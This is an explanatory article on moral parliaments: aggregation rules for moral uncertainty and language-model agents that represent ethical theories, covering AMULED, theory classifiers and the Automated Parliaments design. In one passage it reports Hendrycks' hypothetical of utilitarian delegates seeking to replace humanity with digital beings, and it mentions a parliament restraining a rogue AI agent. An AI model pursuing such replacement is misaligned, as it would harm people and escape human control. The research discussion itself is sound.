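# Moral parliaments built from language models: agents that represent ethical theories and decide together

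## Moral uncertainty and the proposal of a parliament

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one does not know which ethical theory is correct. Every theory that the decision-maker finds at all plausible gets delegates in an imaginary assembly, and theories that seem more probable get more delegates. The delegates then bargain and vote on what the decision-maker should do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in the 2000s for people thinking through their own choices. Since 2023, researchers have built moral parliaments that use language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as the delegates. One model answers as a utilitarian, another as a deontologist, and a rule combines their answers into a decision.

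### Four theories and the doubt between them

The delegates come mostly from four families of ethical theory. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Deontologists judge an act by whether it respects certain duties and rules, and many of them would keep some rules even when breaking them would do more good. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives an example in which a utilitarian might lie to save someone's life, while a deontologist committed to the rule against lying might tell the truth even if the person dies. Virtue ethicists, who trace their approach to Aristotle, start from character and ask what an honest, brave and compassionate person would do. Care ethicists start from relationships, especially those in which one person depends on another, and ask who needs looking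 after and what would meet that need. Each family includes different theories, and two versions of utilitarianism, for instance, can disagree sharply about the same case.

Someone who knows all the facts can still face moral uncertainty, meaning that they don't know which of these views to act on. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more research on malaria wouldn't help her find out.

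A credence is the probability that a decision-maker gives to a theory being correct. Choiceworthiness, as MacAskill and colleagues define it, is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to one theory. Writing choiceworthiness as a number is convenient, but some theories only rank the options, and others treat certain options as incomparable. Whoever assigns a score of 7 out of 10 under such a theory is adding information that the theory doesn't provide.

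Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her credences in moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* counts Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among them. The usual reply is that the true principles are hard to discover, and people have to act anyway.

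### Three rules that need no parliament

Suppose a decision-maker has two options, A and B, and divides her credence among three theories. The numbers are illustrative.

| Theory | Credence | Choiceworthiness of A | Choiceworthiness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 10 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.35 | 0 | 5 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |

Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, she acts on the theory in which she has most credence and ignores the rest. Her favourite is utilitarianism, so she picks A. The rule's main attraction is that she never has to compare one theory's numbers with another's. But the answer depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she divides utilitarianism into two versions, each with credence 0.2 and each favouring A. Deontology is now her favourite at 0.35, so she switches to B, although neither the options nor her opinion of them has changed.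 In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give a more extreme example, in which ten variants of utilitarianism at 9% each lose to egoism at 10%, and the rule can then require an act that she is 90% sure is impermissible. Johan Gustafsson, who co-wrote a defence of the rule in 2014, withdrew his support in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that over a series of choices the rule can recommend a sequence that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory in which the agent has any credence.

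Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the option most likely to be permissible across all the theories. B is the top option under both deontology and virtue ethics, and her credences in them sum to 0.6, so she picks B. Splitting a theory into variants no longer changes the result, which solves the counting problem. But the rule ignores how much is at stake. She would still pick B if A had a value of 10,000 under utilitarianism, because only the top option on each theory counts. She would therefore choose an act with a 49% chance of being a moral atrocity over one with a 51% chance of being very slightly wrong.

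Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. She multiplies each theory's value for an option by her credence in the theory and adds up the results, as in calculating the expected value of a bet. A scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and B scores 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3, so she picks A. This rule has the most support in the recent literature, and MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of it as their default.

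If deontology's value for B rises from 5 to 500, B's score jumps to 176.25 while A's stays at 4, and the values in the other two rows no longer affect the choice. If she then lowered her credence in deontology to 0.02 and moved the difference to utilitarianism, B would still win, 11.25 to 7.3. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory in which the decision-maker has very little credence determines the choice because it assigns enormous values.

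Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. The robot can see a collapsed person in the open room, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are in the closed one. It has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which slightly favours the closed room (−1 against −2), and 0.01 in a deontological theory, which treats abandoning the visible victim as a grave wrong (−10,000 against −1,000). The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one, so the robot chooses the open room, as recommended by the theory in which it has only 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the strongest sense they define. They suggest ranking options by a credence-weighted median instead,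 which they prove is not fanatical at all.

Fanaticism is more troubling because the 500 doesn't measure anything. In the trolley problem, one can save five people by killing one. If someone divides their credence equally between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, the option with the better expected score depends on whether four extra deaths on the utilitarian scale are worse than one broken prohibition on the deontological scale. There is no agreed way to convert between the two scales. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and some think it cannot be solved.

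One group of fixes normalises each theory's values before adding them up. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and the worst available option as the same size for every theory. In the table, this turns every 5, 10 and 500 into a 1, so B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Deontology no longer dominates the decision, but the real differences in stakes are also lost, and with only two options the rule is equivalent to My Favourite Option. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour equalising the variance of each theory's values over a wider set of options. Newberry and Ord point out that methods of this sort can conflict with principles of decision theory or make the rule even harder to apply.

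### Delegates in place of a formula

The parliament was an attempt to avoid these difficulties without finding a better formula. Bostrom (2009) described it in *Moral uncertainty*, a short blog post about his work with Toby Ord. He called it "a kind of metaphor", which he did not think literally correct and which left a good deal open. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues, then vote, and one should do what they decide. In his example, a person assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The egoists would win nearly everything, but the few utilitarians could give up their influence on most issues in return for getting their way on the one they care about most. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risks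 (threats to humanity's long-term survival) and otherwise live selfishly.

Newberry and Ord turned the sketch into a procedure. If credences are whole percentages, the parliament has a hundred seats. Before voting, the delegates may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise that several delegations can accept. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion. Oddly, the delegates are wrong about how the winner is chosen, as they were in Bostrom's post. They expect proportional chances voting, a lottery in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

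The delegates' false belief that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome encourages them to compromise. Under ordinary majority rule, a bloc of 51 delegates has no reason to listen to the other 49. If every vote shifts the odds, a large bloc gains by making concessions even to a small one, because the votes it fails to win over may decide the outcome. Counting the votes in the ordinary way afterwards avoids the lottery's drawback, which is that it would occasionally pick an option with hardly any support. Real legislators would soon discover the deception, but, as Newberry and Ord point out, we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't.

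Newberry and Ord give the example of a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry for dinner. Her credence is 40% in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a deontological ban on pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, which she would enjoy most. My Favourite Option selects the clams, which are permissible with probability 0.5. In the parliament, sixty delegates are firmly against the pie, ten of them are firmly against the clams as well, and none strongly objects to the curry, although many would prefer another dish. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry. They admit that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict, so this is an educated guess about how the delegates would negotiate. A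 machine version would have to replace that guess with an actual negotiation.

If it works, the parliament avoids each of the earlier problems. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same power whether one counts them as one party or as ten parties of nine. Delegates can use their bargaining power where their theory has most at stake, which My Favourite Option does not allow. Nobody has to place utilitarian and deontological values on one scale, because a theory's power depends on its seats, which are allocated by credence. Huge values therefore do not give a theory more seats. Raising deontology's value for B from 5 to 500 makes its 35 delegates less willing to compromise but does not add to their number.

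Some of this depends on the delegates having something to bargain over. If they vote only on the choice between A and B in the table above, they have no middle option to agree on and no other vote to trade. Forty vote for A and sixty for B, so B wins, and it would still win if utilitarianism valued A at 10,000. In this case the parliament ignores stakes, just as My Favourite Option does. It does better only when there is a third option or a second issue, and when the delegates look for a deal.

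When a middle option exists, the parliament can reach results that no version of expected choiceworthiness can. Newberry and Ord argue this with a diagram, but a numerical example also shows it. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, option B is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise C is worth 5 on both. Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted average of the two theories' values, with weights that reflect both the credences and the exchange rate between the scales. C always averages 5, while either A or B averages at least 5.5 whatever the weights, so C never wins. If C were worth 6 on both theories, it would win only when the weight on each theory was between about 0.44 and 0.56. Delegates who each found the other side's favourite barely tolerable could well agree on C. This counts in the parliament's favour only to the extent that one shares the intuition that a morally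 unsure person should look for such compromises.

The proposal also has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord concede that its verdicts can be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and that they have described a family of procedures more than a single one. Political theorists have never agreed on the best way to run a parliament, and the same disagreement applies to a moral parliament. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) later applied formal bargaining theory to the same problem.

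Newberry and Ord also observe that the older rules can all be redescribed as degenerate parliaments. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. In My Favourite Option, delegates approve or reject each option and may not make deals. In expected choiceworthiness, delegates score the options, also without deals, and the highest total wins. Bostrom's proposal added negotiation. A system that only collects scores from several "delegates" and averages them by credence is therefore computing expected choiceworthiness, and it keeps that rule's problems of fanaticism and comparison.

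### From imaginary delegates to software

The case for building moral uncertainty into machines starts from the fact that people disagree about ethics. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) takes two arguments from the philosopher Kyle Bogosian. The first is that these disagreements make it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate. The second is that, with opinion so divided, a machine built on any single theory is statistically unlikely to judge correctly.

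In an early attempt without language models, Ecoffet and Lehman trained software agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards) in small grid worlds modelled on trolley problems. In one of their schemes, a separate sub-agent represented each ethical theory. Each sub-agent had an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the votes were weighted by the credence in its theory. The sub-agents voted tactically. One that slightly preferred an action might use all its votes on it, and an action that was no theory's first choice could not win, however good a compromise it was. The sub-agents could vote but not negotiate, and they did not reach the compromises that a moral parliament is meant to produce.

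Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explicitly called for a machine parliament in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to research on catastrophic risks from AI. In one paragraph of an appendix, they propose that sub-agents submit their decisions to an "automated moral parliament", and they list four benefits. Designers would be less likely to leave out a morally important factor than if they relied on one theory. The system would be harder to game because it would have several overlapping judges instead of one. A component unsure of its judgment could ask humans for help. The parliament might also restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a person could.

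No experiment supports these hopes, and some are more plausible than others. Asking humans for help and acting quickly have little to do with parliaments, since a single system could be built to do either. The claim about gaming is more specific to parliaments, but it assumes that the sub-agents make different mistakes. If they are all copies of one language model with different instructions, an argument that fools one may well fool the rest.

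Hendrycks (2023) returned to the idea at greater length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. His example gives 40% of the delegates to utilitarianism, 30% to Kantianism (the best-known form of deontology, after Immanuel Kant) and 30% to virtue ethics. The utilitarian delegates would like to replace humanity with digital beings that use resources more efficiently. The Kantians are adamantly opposed, but do not care whether people live well. The two sides agree that humans will survive and their well-being will be maximised, which leaves people much better off than if either delegation had ruled alone. Hendrycks says that such a parliament, combined with other safeguards, would probably lower the chance of catastrophe, though it would not guarantee this.

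The deal is neat because the delegates oversimplify their theories. Kant thought that people have a duty to help others, so a faithful Kantian would care about human well-being and make different demands. The virtue ethicists hold nearly a third of the seats but play no part in the example. The quality of the bargain depends on how well each delegate represents its theory, and in a machine version that is up to whoever builds the delegates.

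A theory agent is a language model set up to judge from one ethical theory, and it is called a delegate when it sits in a parliament. There are three common ways to make one. The simplest is a prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, which might instruct it to reason as a strict utilitarian or include passages from John Stuart Mill. A builder can also add few-shot examples to the prompt, which are a handful of sample cases with the verdicts that the theory implies, for the model to imitate. In fine-tuning, the builder trains an existing model further on hundreds or thousands of such cases. This changes the model's internal parameters, so it tends to judge by the theory even without an instruction to do so. To use Bostrom's trick with the delegates' beliefs, someone also has to write the false description of the voting rule into the prompt, and it may or may not affect how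 the model bargains.

The calls to automate the parliament conflate agents that represent ethical theories with agents that represent groups of people. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak of the ethical beliefs of multiple stakeholders. Hendrycks describes a simulated assembly of stakeholders but, a few paragraphs later, allocates seats by how likely each theory is to be true. If 70% of a hospital's patients oppose euthanasia, opponents hold 70 seats out of 100 in a parliament of patients. In a parliament of theories, they could hold 20 or 90, depending on the decision-maker's credence in each theory. The agents also fail in different ways. One that speaks for patients fails if it misreports what patients think, while a Kantian agent fails if it departs from Kant, however many patients agree with it.

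The distinction between representing theories and representing people is less clear when credences come from public opinion. Szabo and colleagues define a theory's credence as the extent to which a society advocates it, and Ecoffet and Lehman would let a designer set credences by surveying the people affected. In both cases the seats still belong to theories, but people's views determine how many each theory gets.

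## Theory agents that score or vote without talking to one another

The simplest machine version of a moral parliament has no negotiation. Each theory agent gets the same situation and list of options, and rates every option without seeing the other agents' ratings. A formula, called an aggregation rule, then turns the ratings into a decision. This design takes little compute, and anyone can check afterwards which agent gave which rating. But much of the moral judgement lies in the formula, and two formulas that look equally sensible can produce opposite decisions from the same ratings.

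### Voting on a budget

The main forerunner is a set of trolley-problem experiments by Ecoffet and Lehman. They started from a principle they call proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on how large its numbers are. They then tried two voting schemes that respect this principle.

In the first scheme, Nash voting, each sub-agent has a budget of votes that must last an entire episode, and sub-agents tend to vote tactically by spending it all on their favourites. They learn how to vote by playing against one another, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing its votes alone. In practice, training often failed to converge. In the trolley problem, where flipping a switch harms one bystander and spares X people, the theory with more credence determined the outcome whether X was two or two hundred.

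Small changes to the set-up weakened this pattern. When Ecoffet and Lehman ran two trolley problems in a row without revealing how many people would be on the track in the second, the sub-agents began to save votes if the first had low stakes. When sub-agents trained against opponents whose theory they couldn't predict, a compromise option occasionally won.

The other scheme, variance voting, removes tactical voting by computing each theory's votes directly from its values. The program subtracts the theory's average value over the available actions, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by the credence in that theory and adds up the results across theories. Ecoffet and Lehman tested both schemes on a trolley problem with three options, which the two theories value as follows.

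| Theory | Push a large man onto the track | Switch to a track with two people | Do nothing (X people harmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the switch is neither theory's first choice. Nash voting almost never chose it, while variance voting readily did. If X is 5 and the agent faces only this choice, the switch wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75. So simple arithmetic can produce a compromise, provided that someone has included it as an option and both theories rate it highly enough.

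The drawback of variance voting is that an option no theory would take can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. With X again set to 5, utilitarianism originally needs a credence above 0.5 to get the switch flipped. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 0.89, because −300 spreads the utilitarian values so widely that the difference between one victim and five almost vanishes once they are normalized. Deleting any option that every theory rejects works here, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend the fix to more complicated cases. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

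### Three text classifiers and a weighted sum

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their theories' values by hand. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Masashi Takeshita and two colleagues at Hokkaido University got the values from language models instead. They fine-tuned separate copies of DeBERTa-v3-large, a 2021 model that classifies text but can't hold a conversation, on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue portions of ETHICS, a dataset of short moral examples.

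The utilitarian model gives a number. The deontological model gives the probability that an act is permissible for someone in the role "I am a human". The virtue model chooses, from 695 words for character traits, the one that best fits the act, and the act's score is how positive or negative that word is in a sentiment dictionary.

Takeshita and colleagues combined these unlike outputs using a four-step version of expected choiceworthiness. The program first merges any theories whose numbers share a scale. If a theory only ranks the options, each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The program then normalises every theory's scores by their standard deviation, and finally weights them by credence (equal in this experiment) and sums them. Ideally, the standard deviation would come from a broad sample of acts, so that a theory's scores would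 differ only slightly when the choice hardly matters under that theory. Such a sample is hard to choose, and Takeshita and colleagues used only the options at hand. With two options, this makes the gap between the scores the same size for every theory, so with equal credences the procedure becomes a majority vote.

The combined system matched the labels for 82.3% of the short descriptions of acts it was tested on, which came from the commonsense portion of the ETHICS dataset. Individually, the virtue model scored 77.1%, the utilitarian model 76.5% and the deontological model 71.5%. Guessing would score 50%.

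The apparent gain is weak evidence that consulting several theories helps, because averaging classifiers that make different mistakes tends to improve results on any task. The comparison is also with ordinary opinion, which none of the theories is guaranteed to match. Finally, the training data follow the theories only loosely. Crowdworkers without special training wrote ETHICS, and its utilitarian examples concern the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

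In a second, very small test, three doctoral students in philosophy looked at 20 pairs of acts and found 16 clear enough to judge. The combined system matched their judgments on 14 pairs. Delphi, a single model trained on a large collection of everyday moral judgments, matched them on 13. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. Neither test included moral dilemmas, where one would expect the theories to disagree.

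### How AMULED turns five opinions into a reward

Chat models can give reasons along with ratings, and they can adopt a theory from a prompt alone. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used these abilities in AMULED, a training method they present in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. A language model rates a small reinforcement-learning agent's possible next actions, and the combined ratings become part of the agent's reward.

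Training starts with the practical task alone, such as reaching a goal quickly, which produces a base policy with no ethics in it. In the next phase, software describes the agent's current situation in words to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, under five prompts. All five explain the same families of theory: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice ethics. The prompts differ only in one line, which gives a credence of 1.0 to one family and 0.0 to the rest. The families are broad. The consequentialist description includes both utilitarianism and ethical egoism (the view that each person should pursue their own interest), and the deontological one includes both Kant's ethics and divine command theory. Under each prompt, the model reasons in writing and then assigns a probability to every available action, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

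The result is a table, which Dubey and colleagues call a belief matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each action. They combine the rows with a method engineers use to merge readings from several sensors, treating each theory as a sensor.

The method first measures conflict. For each pair of agents it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

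Here p and q are the two agents' rows, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. The divergence is zero when the rows are identical and grows as they differ. An agent's credibility is the inverse of its average divergence from the other four, so an agent that agrees with the rest counts for more. The method then multiplies credibility by a factor that rises with the entropy of the agent's own row, which favours agents that spread their belief over several actions. It rescales these products to add up to 1 and uses them as weights to average the five rows.

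The last step comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for combining evidence from several sources. According to *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), its recent uses include merging the evaluations of several language models that act as judges. The theory lets a source assign belief to a set of options without dividing that belief among them. AMULED's agents rate only single actions, so Dempster's rule reduces to multiplying the sources' beliefs in each action and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

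AMULED applies the rule to the averaged row by combining it with itself four times, which is the same as raising each entry to the fifth power and rescaling. An average of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four actions becomes roughly 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.001. This step keeps the actions in the same order but gives the top action a much larger share.

The agent's reward is the figure for the action it takes. A penalty for drifting from the base policy offsets this reward, so that the agent can still do its job.

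### Milk, babies and grandmothers

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two small simulations adapted from Wu and Lin's *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. Eleven babies lie on the grid, five crying and six asleep. Moving onto a baby's square soothes it if it is crying and wakes it if it is asleep. There are 3,432 shortest routes, so the robot can often soothe crying babies and avoid waking sleeping ones without taking a longer route.

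The base policy took a shortest route and ignored the babies. After training with AMULED, the robot did nearly as well on the ethical goals as one with a hand-written reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one. It also beat a robot trained on simulated human feedback from a rule-based script. But AMULED's robot didn't always find an ideal path to the milk. GPT-4o-mini's output would identify a sleeping baby to the right and label waking it as wrong, but still select a move to the right because the milk lay in that direction, even when moving up would have brought the robot just as close. The larger GPT-4o did better with a similar prompt.

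The other simulation is a five-lane road on which a car overtakes slower traffic for 300 time steps. Some lanes contain trapped grandmothers, whom the car rescues by driving through their position. The car's first priority is to avoid collisions, but it should also change lanes as little as possible and rescue as many grandmothers as it can. This task is harder, because a rescue may mean steering towards another car. A hand-written reward of 400 points per grandmother and 20 for staying in lane produced a reckless car that collided often. Scripted human feedback led to about 10 rescues and 4 collisions on average. AMULED's car rescued more than that, though fewer than the reckless one, and kept more of its original driving skill. It still collided more often than the base policy.

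Each theory agent also trained a robot and a car by itself. The care agent came closest to ideal behaviour towards the crying babies, and AMULED's robot behaved much like it. On the road, the consequentialist agent mostly stayed in its lane and rescued fewer grandmothers than the others did, which is odd for a theory about outcomes. (GPT-4o-mini with no theory, told only to behave as a moral agent, woke more babies than the theory agents did.)

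We can learn little about moral uncertainty from these tasks, because the theories hardly disagree about them. None of the five families favours waking babies or abandoning grandmothers. The conflict is between acting ethically and completing the task, and Dubey and colleagues decided in advance which behaviour counted as ethical. The results do suggest that a language model can replace a hand-written reward, at least in a toy world.

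Dubey and colleagues also trained agents with three simpler rules in place of AMULED's own. Under majority vote, each theory agent backs its top action, and the winning action gets a reward of 1. Under maximum belief, an action's score is the highest belief any agent gives it, rescaled. The third rule uses the plain mean of the agents' beliefs. Over 50 episodes per rule, AMULED's rule mostly did best on the ethical goals, except for lane changes. In the milk task, maximum belief came closest to it. In the driving task, only majority vote came close, and only on the number of rescues.

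It is hard to tell what produced the advantage, because AMULED's rule differs from the mean in both its weights and its fifth power, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The fifth power also makes the differences in reward larger. If the penalty for leaving the base policy stays the same, larger differences will move the agent further from that policy, regardless of which moral views are being combined. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger incentive to change rather than from a better way of combining those views.

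### The same ratings, opposite decisions

A simple example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Five agents with equal credence rate two actions, L and R. Three mildly prefer L, at 0.55 to 0.45, and two strongly prefer R, at 0.95 to 0.05.

L wins a majority vote, three to two. R wins on the mean, at 0.65, because two agents prefer it strongly while three prefer L only mildly. Plain Dempster's rule, applied directly to the five agents, multiplies their beliefs. L gets 0.55³ × 0.05², about 0.0004, and R gets 0.45³ × 0.95², about 0.082. After rescaling, R has 99.5%, even though the agents are divided.

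The multiplication makes sense for independent sources. If two witnesses who have never met give the same account, their agreement justifies more confidence than either account alone. By the same logic, five agents that each put 0.6 on an action yield a combined 0.88. But five prompts to one language model are more like one witness interviewed five times, so their agreement should raise confidence by less than the multiplication does.

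Multiplication also gives every agent a veto. Suppose four agents rate L at 0.99, and the fifth rates L at 0 and R at 1. The product for L is zero, so R wins with 100%, although the other four agents nearly ruled R out. If one of those four then rated R at 0, both products would be zero and the rule would give no answer.

Plain Dempster's rule treats any zero as a veto, whatever the reason for it. A veto may be desirable for a theory with absolute prohibitions, but a language model may also write a zero because it has misread the situation, as GPT-4o-mini did on the milk grid, or because it has rounded 0.004 down.

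| Rule | Three agents at 0.55 for L, two at 0.05 | Four agents at 0.99 for L, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | L, 3 to 2 | L, 4 to 1 |
| Maximum belief | R, 63% | R, 50.3% |
| Mean | R, 65% | L, 79% |
| Plain Dempster's rule | R, 99.5% | R, 100% |
| AMULED's rule | R, 69% or 76% | L, over 99.99% |

AMULED averages before it multiplies, so no single agent has a veto, and an action scores zero only if all five agents give it zero. In the first case, its rule gives R 76% with natural logarithms in the entropy factor and 69% with base 2. In the second case, the lone objector has almost no effect on the result. Maximum belief has a different flaw, since one enthusiastic agent can get an action chosen even when all the others rate it terrible.

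All of these rules share another ambiguity. An agent's belief of 0.95 in R may mean that its theory clearly favours R, or that R is far better than L by the theory's standards. A utilitarian could be certain that saving one minute is better than saving none and still not care much. An agent that must divide one unit of belief cannot separately report that the stakes are high. Takeshita and colleagues noticed the same problem with their classifiers, whose probabilities do not measure choiceworthiness.

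### Trimming the extremes

Statisticians often handle extreme values by dropping some of them before taking an average, and Szabo and colleagues adapted this method, called a trimmed mean, to moral theories. For each option, their rule drops the theories that rate it lowest, up to a combined credence of k, and those that rate it highest, up to the same limit, where k is less than one half. It then averages the remaining ratings, weighted by credence. In their firefighting example, the robot has only 0.01 credence in deontology, so a k of 0.1 removes the deontological ratings of −10,000 and −1,000. The robot then enters the closed room, as the theory with 0.99 of its credence recommends.

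Szabo and colleagues prove that theories can dominate a trimmed mean if and only if their combined credence exceeds k. Trimming as far as possible leaves the median, which they consider a complete solution to fanaticism. However, a theory with more than half the credence then determines every decision, however much is at stake according to the others. They lean towards moderate trimming.

With only a few agents, though, k trims ratings in large steps, and the choice of k can again decide the winner. In the first toy case each agent has a credence of 0.2, so any k below 0.2 trims nothing. From 0.2 up to 0.4, the rule drops one rating at each end, and R wins by about 0.62 to 0.38. From 0.4 upwards, only the middle rating remains, and L wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

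Trimming is most useful when agents can give any number as a rating. If each agent's ratings must add up to 1, one of five equal agents can move an option's mean by at most 0.2, so a single extreme rating does limited damage even without trimming. Like the veto, trimming also doesn't take into account why a rating is extreme. It drops the lowest rating whether that rating reflects an absolute ban on torture or a misread prompt.

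A system can check each theory's ratings for mistakes before combining the theories. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that collects ratings of each case from several language models and pools them separately for each theory. If four models rate an act as permissible under Kantian ethics and a fifth rates it at zero under the same theory, the zero is probably an error, but a zero under a different theory may be what that theory implies.

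All these rules give a theory the same weight for every option in a given choice. Szabo and Modgil (2026) question that in *Accounting for Context*. In their example, a small robot in a burning hospital must save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, in a country under blockade. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot can't work out in time. So they reduce the credence in utilitarianism only for the option of saving the insulin, because its forecast for that option is unreliable.

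The change is reasonable, but it can make the formula choose an option that every theory rates lower than the alternative. Suppose one theory rates A at 10 and B at 11, and another rates A at 1 and B at 2. Delegates in a real assembly would vote for B, since both theories favor it. But if the first and second theories have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for A, and 0.1 and 0.9 for B, then A scores 9.1 and B scores 2.9, so the formula chooses A. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, can do this. They regard it as a relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled, and not necessarily as a fault.

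### Whether this is a parliament

AMULED has delegates and a way of counting their opinions, but it lacks the bargaining before the count that was proposed by Bostrom and by Newberry and Ord. Its agents choose from a fixed list and can't propose new options. The shortest route to the milk takes 14 moves, and most of them matter little to a care ethicist. In a parliament, a care delegate would give up its say over the empty squares in return for getting its way next to a crying baby. AMULED's agents rate each move separately, so they can't trade influence or save it for later moves.

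AMULED's weighting works against the purpose of a parliament, which is to let a small party win on the issue it cares about most. In the first toy case, the two agents that strongly prefer R hold 40% of the credence. AMULED's formula reduces their share to about a fifth, partly because they are in the minority and partly because they are sure. This makes sense for thermometers, where one that disagrees with the rest is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with the others may be right.

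Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting uses no language, but it is closer to a parliament than AMULED is. Each sub-agent has limited votes, so it can save them for the decisions that matter most under its theory, and it learns to take account of how the others vote. AMULED is more like a panel of judges who each give a score.

Members of a panel can't persuade one another, which is an advantage because language models change their verdicts when they talk. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents discussed moral cases for six rounds and were then more willing to approve of breaking a moral norm for the greater good than the same model was when answering alone. This happened with all six models tested. The agents had not been assigned ethical theories.

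## Theory agents that debate and revise one another's answers

Agents that score options in isolation can choose only from the options they receive. If none of those is a good compromise, no formula for combining their scores will produce one. Agents that read and rewrite one another's answers might produce one, and they might also notice objections that an agent working alone would miss. But their verdicts are harder to interpret, because an agent that changes its verdict may be responding to a better argument or just copying the previous speaker.

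### Passing answers round a circle

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a machine parliament designed around delegates rewriting one another's answers. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that writes an answer following the delegate's theory, a modifier that rewrites other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores any answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the theory.

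Each delegate's generator answers the question. The answers then pass from delegate to delegate in a circle, and each delegate's modifier revises every answer except the one that delegate started. With three delegates, this produces three answers and six revisions. All the evaluators then score all the finished answers, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about twenty people on a desert island who must share limited food. Each row below shows one answer and its two revisions.

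| First answer | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologist: equal shares, because everyone has an equal right to food | Utilitarian: shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, with basic needs met | Virtue ethicist: the same, but nobody should lie about their needs |
| Utilitarian: larger portions for people who can do more for the group | Virtue ethicist: as much as each person needs to be productive, and people should donate any extra | Deontologist: the same, but donating is a moral obligation |
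| Virtue ethicist: food for those in need, to protect the weak | Deontologist: food for everyone, as is their right, but those in need have priority | Utilitarian: the same, but whatever is left over rewards productive work |

The answer in the last row comes closest to what a moral parliament should produce. Under it, everyone eats, the weak have priority, and people still have a reason to fish. The utilitarian's answer also improves from the other delegates' point of view, because food is no longer allocated according to people's usefulness.

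The deontologist does less well. The first revision removes equal shares, and the deontologist's modifier can't restore them because no modifier revises an answer that its own delegate began. The delegate can only give the finished version a low score. The deontologist also changes little in the utilitarian's answer, where it makes a virtuous donation obligatory but the same people get the same food. If an evaluator responds more to a theory's vocabulary than to what the answer would do, a modifier could earn high scores by adding a few words about duty to every answer.

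The seating order also affects the outcome. If the agents passed their answers in the other direction, the virtue ethicist would receive the deontologist's proposal for equal shares before the utilitarian did, and might keep it but ask the strong to give some food away. The utilitarian would then revise a different answer.

### Teaching a modifier to compromise

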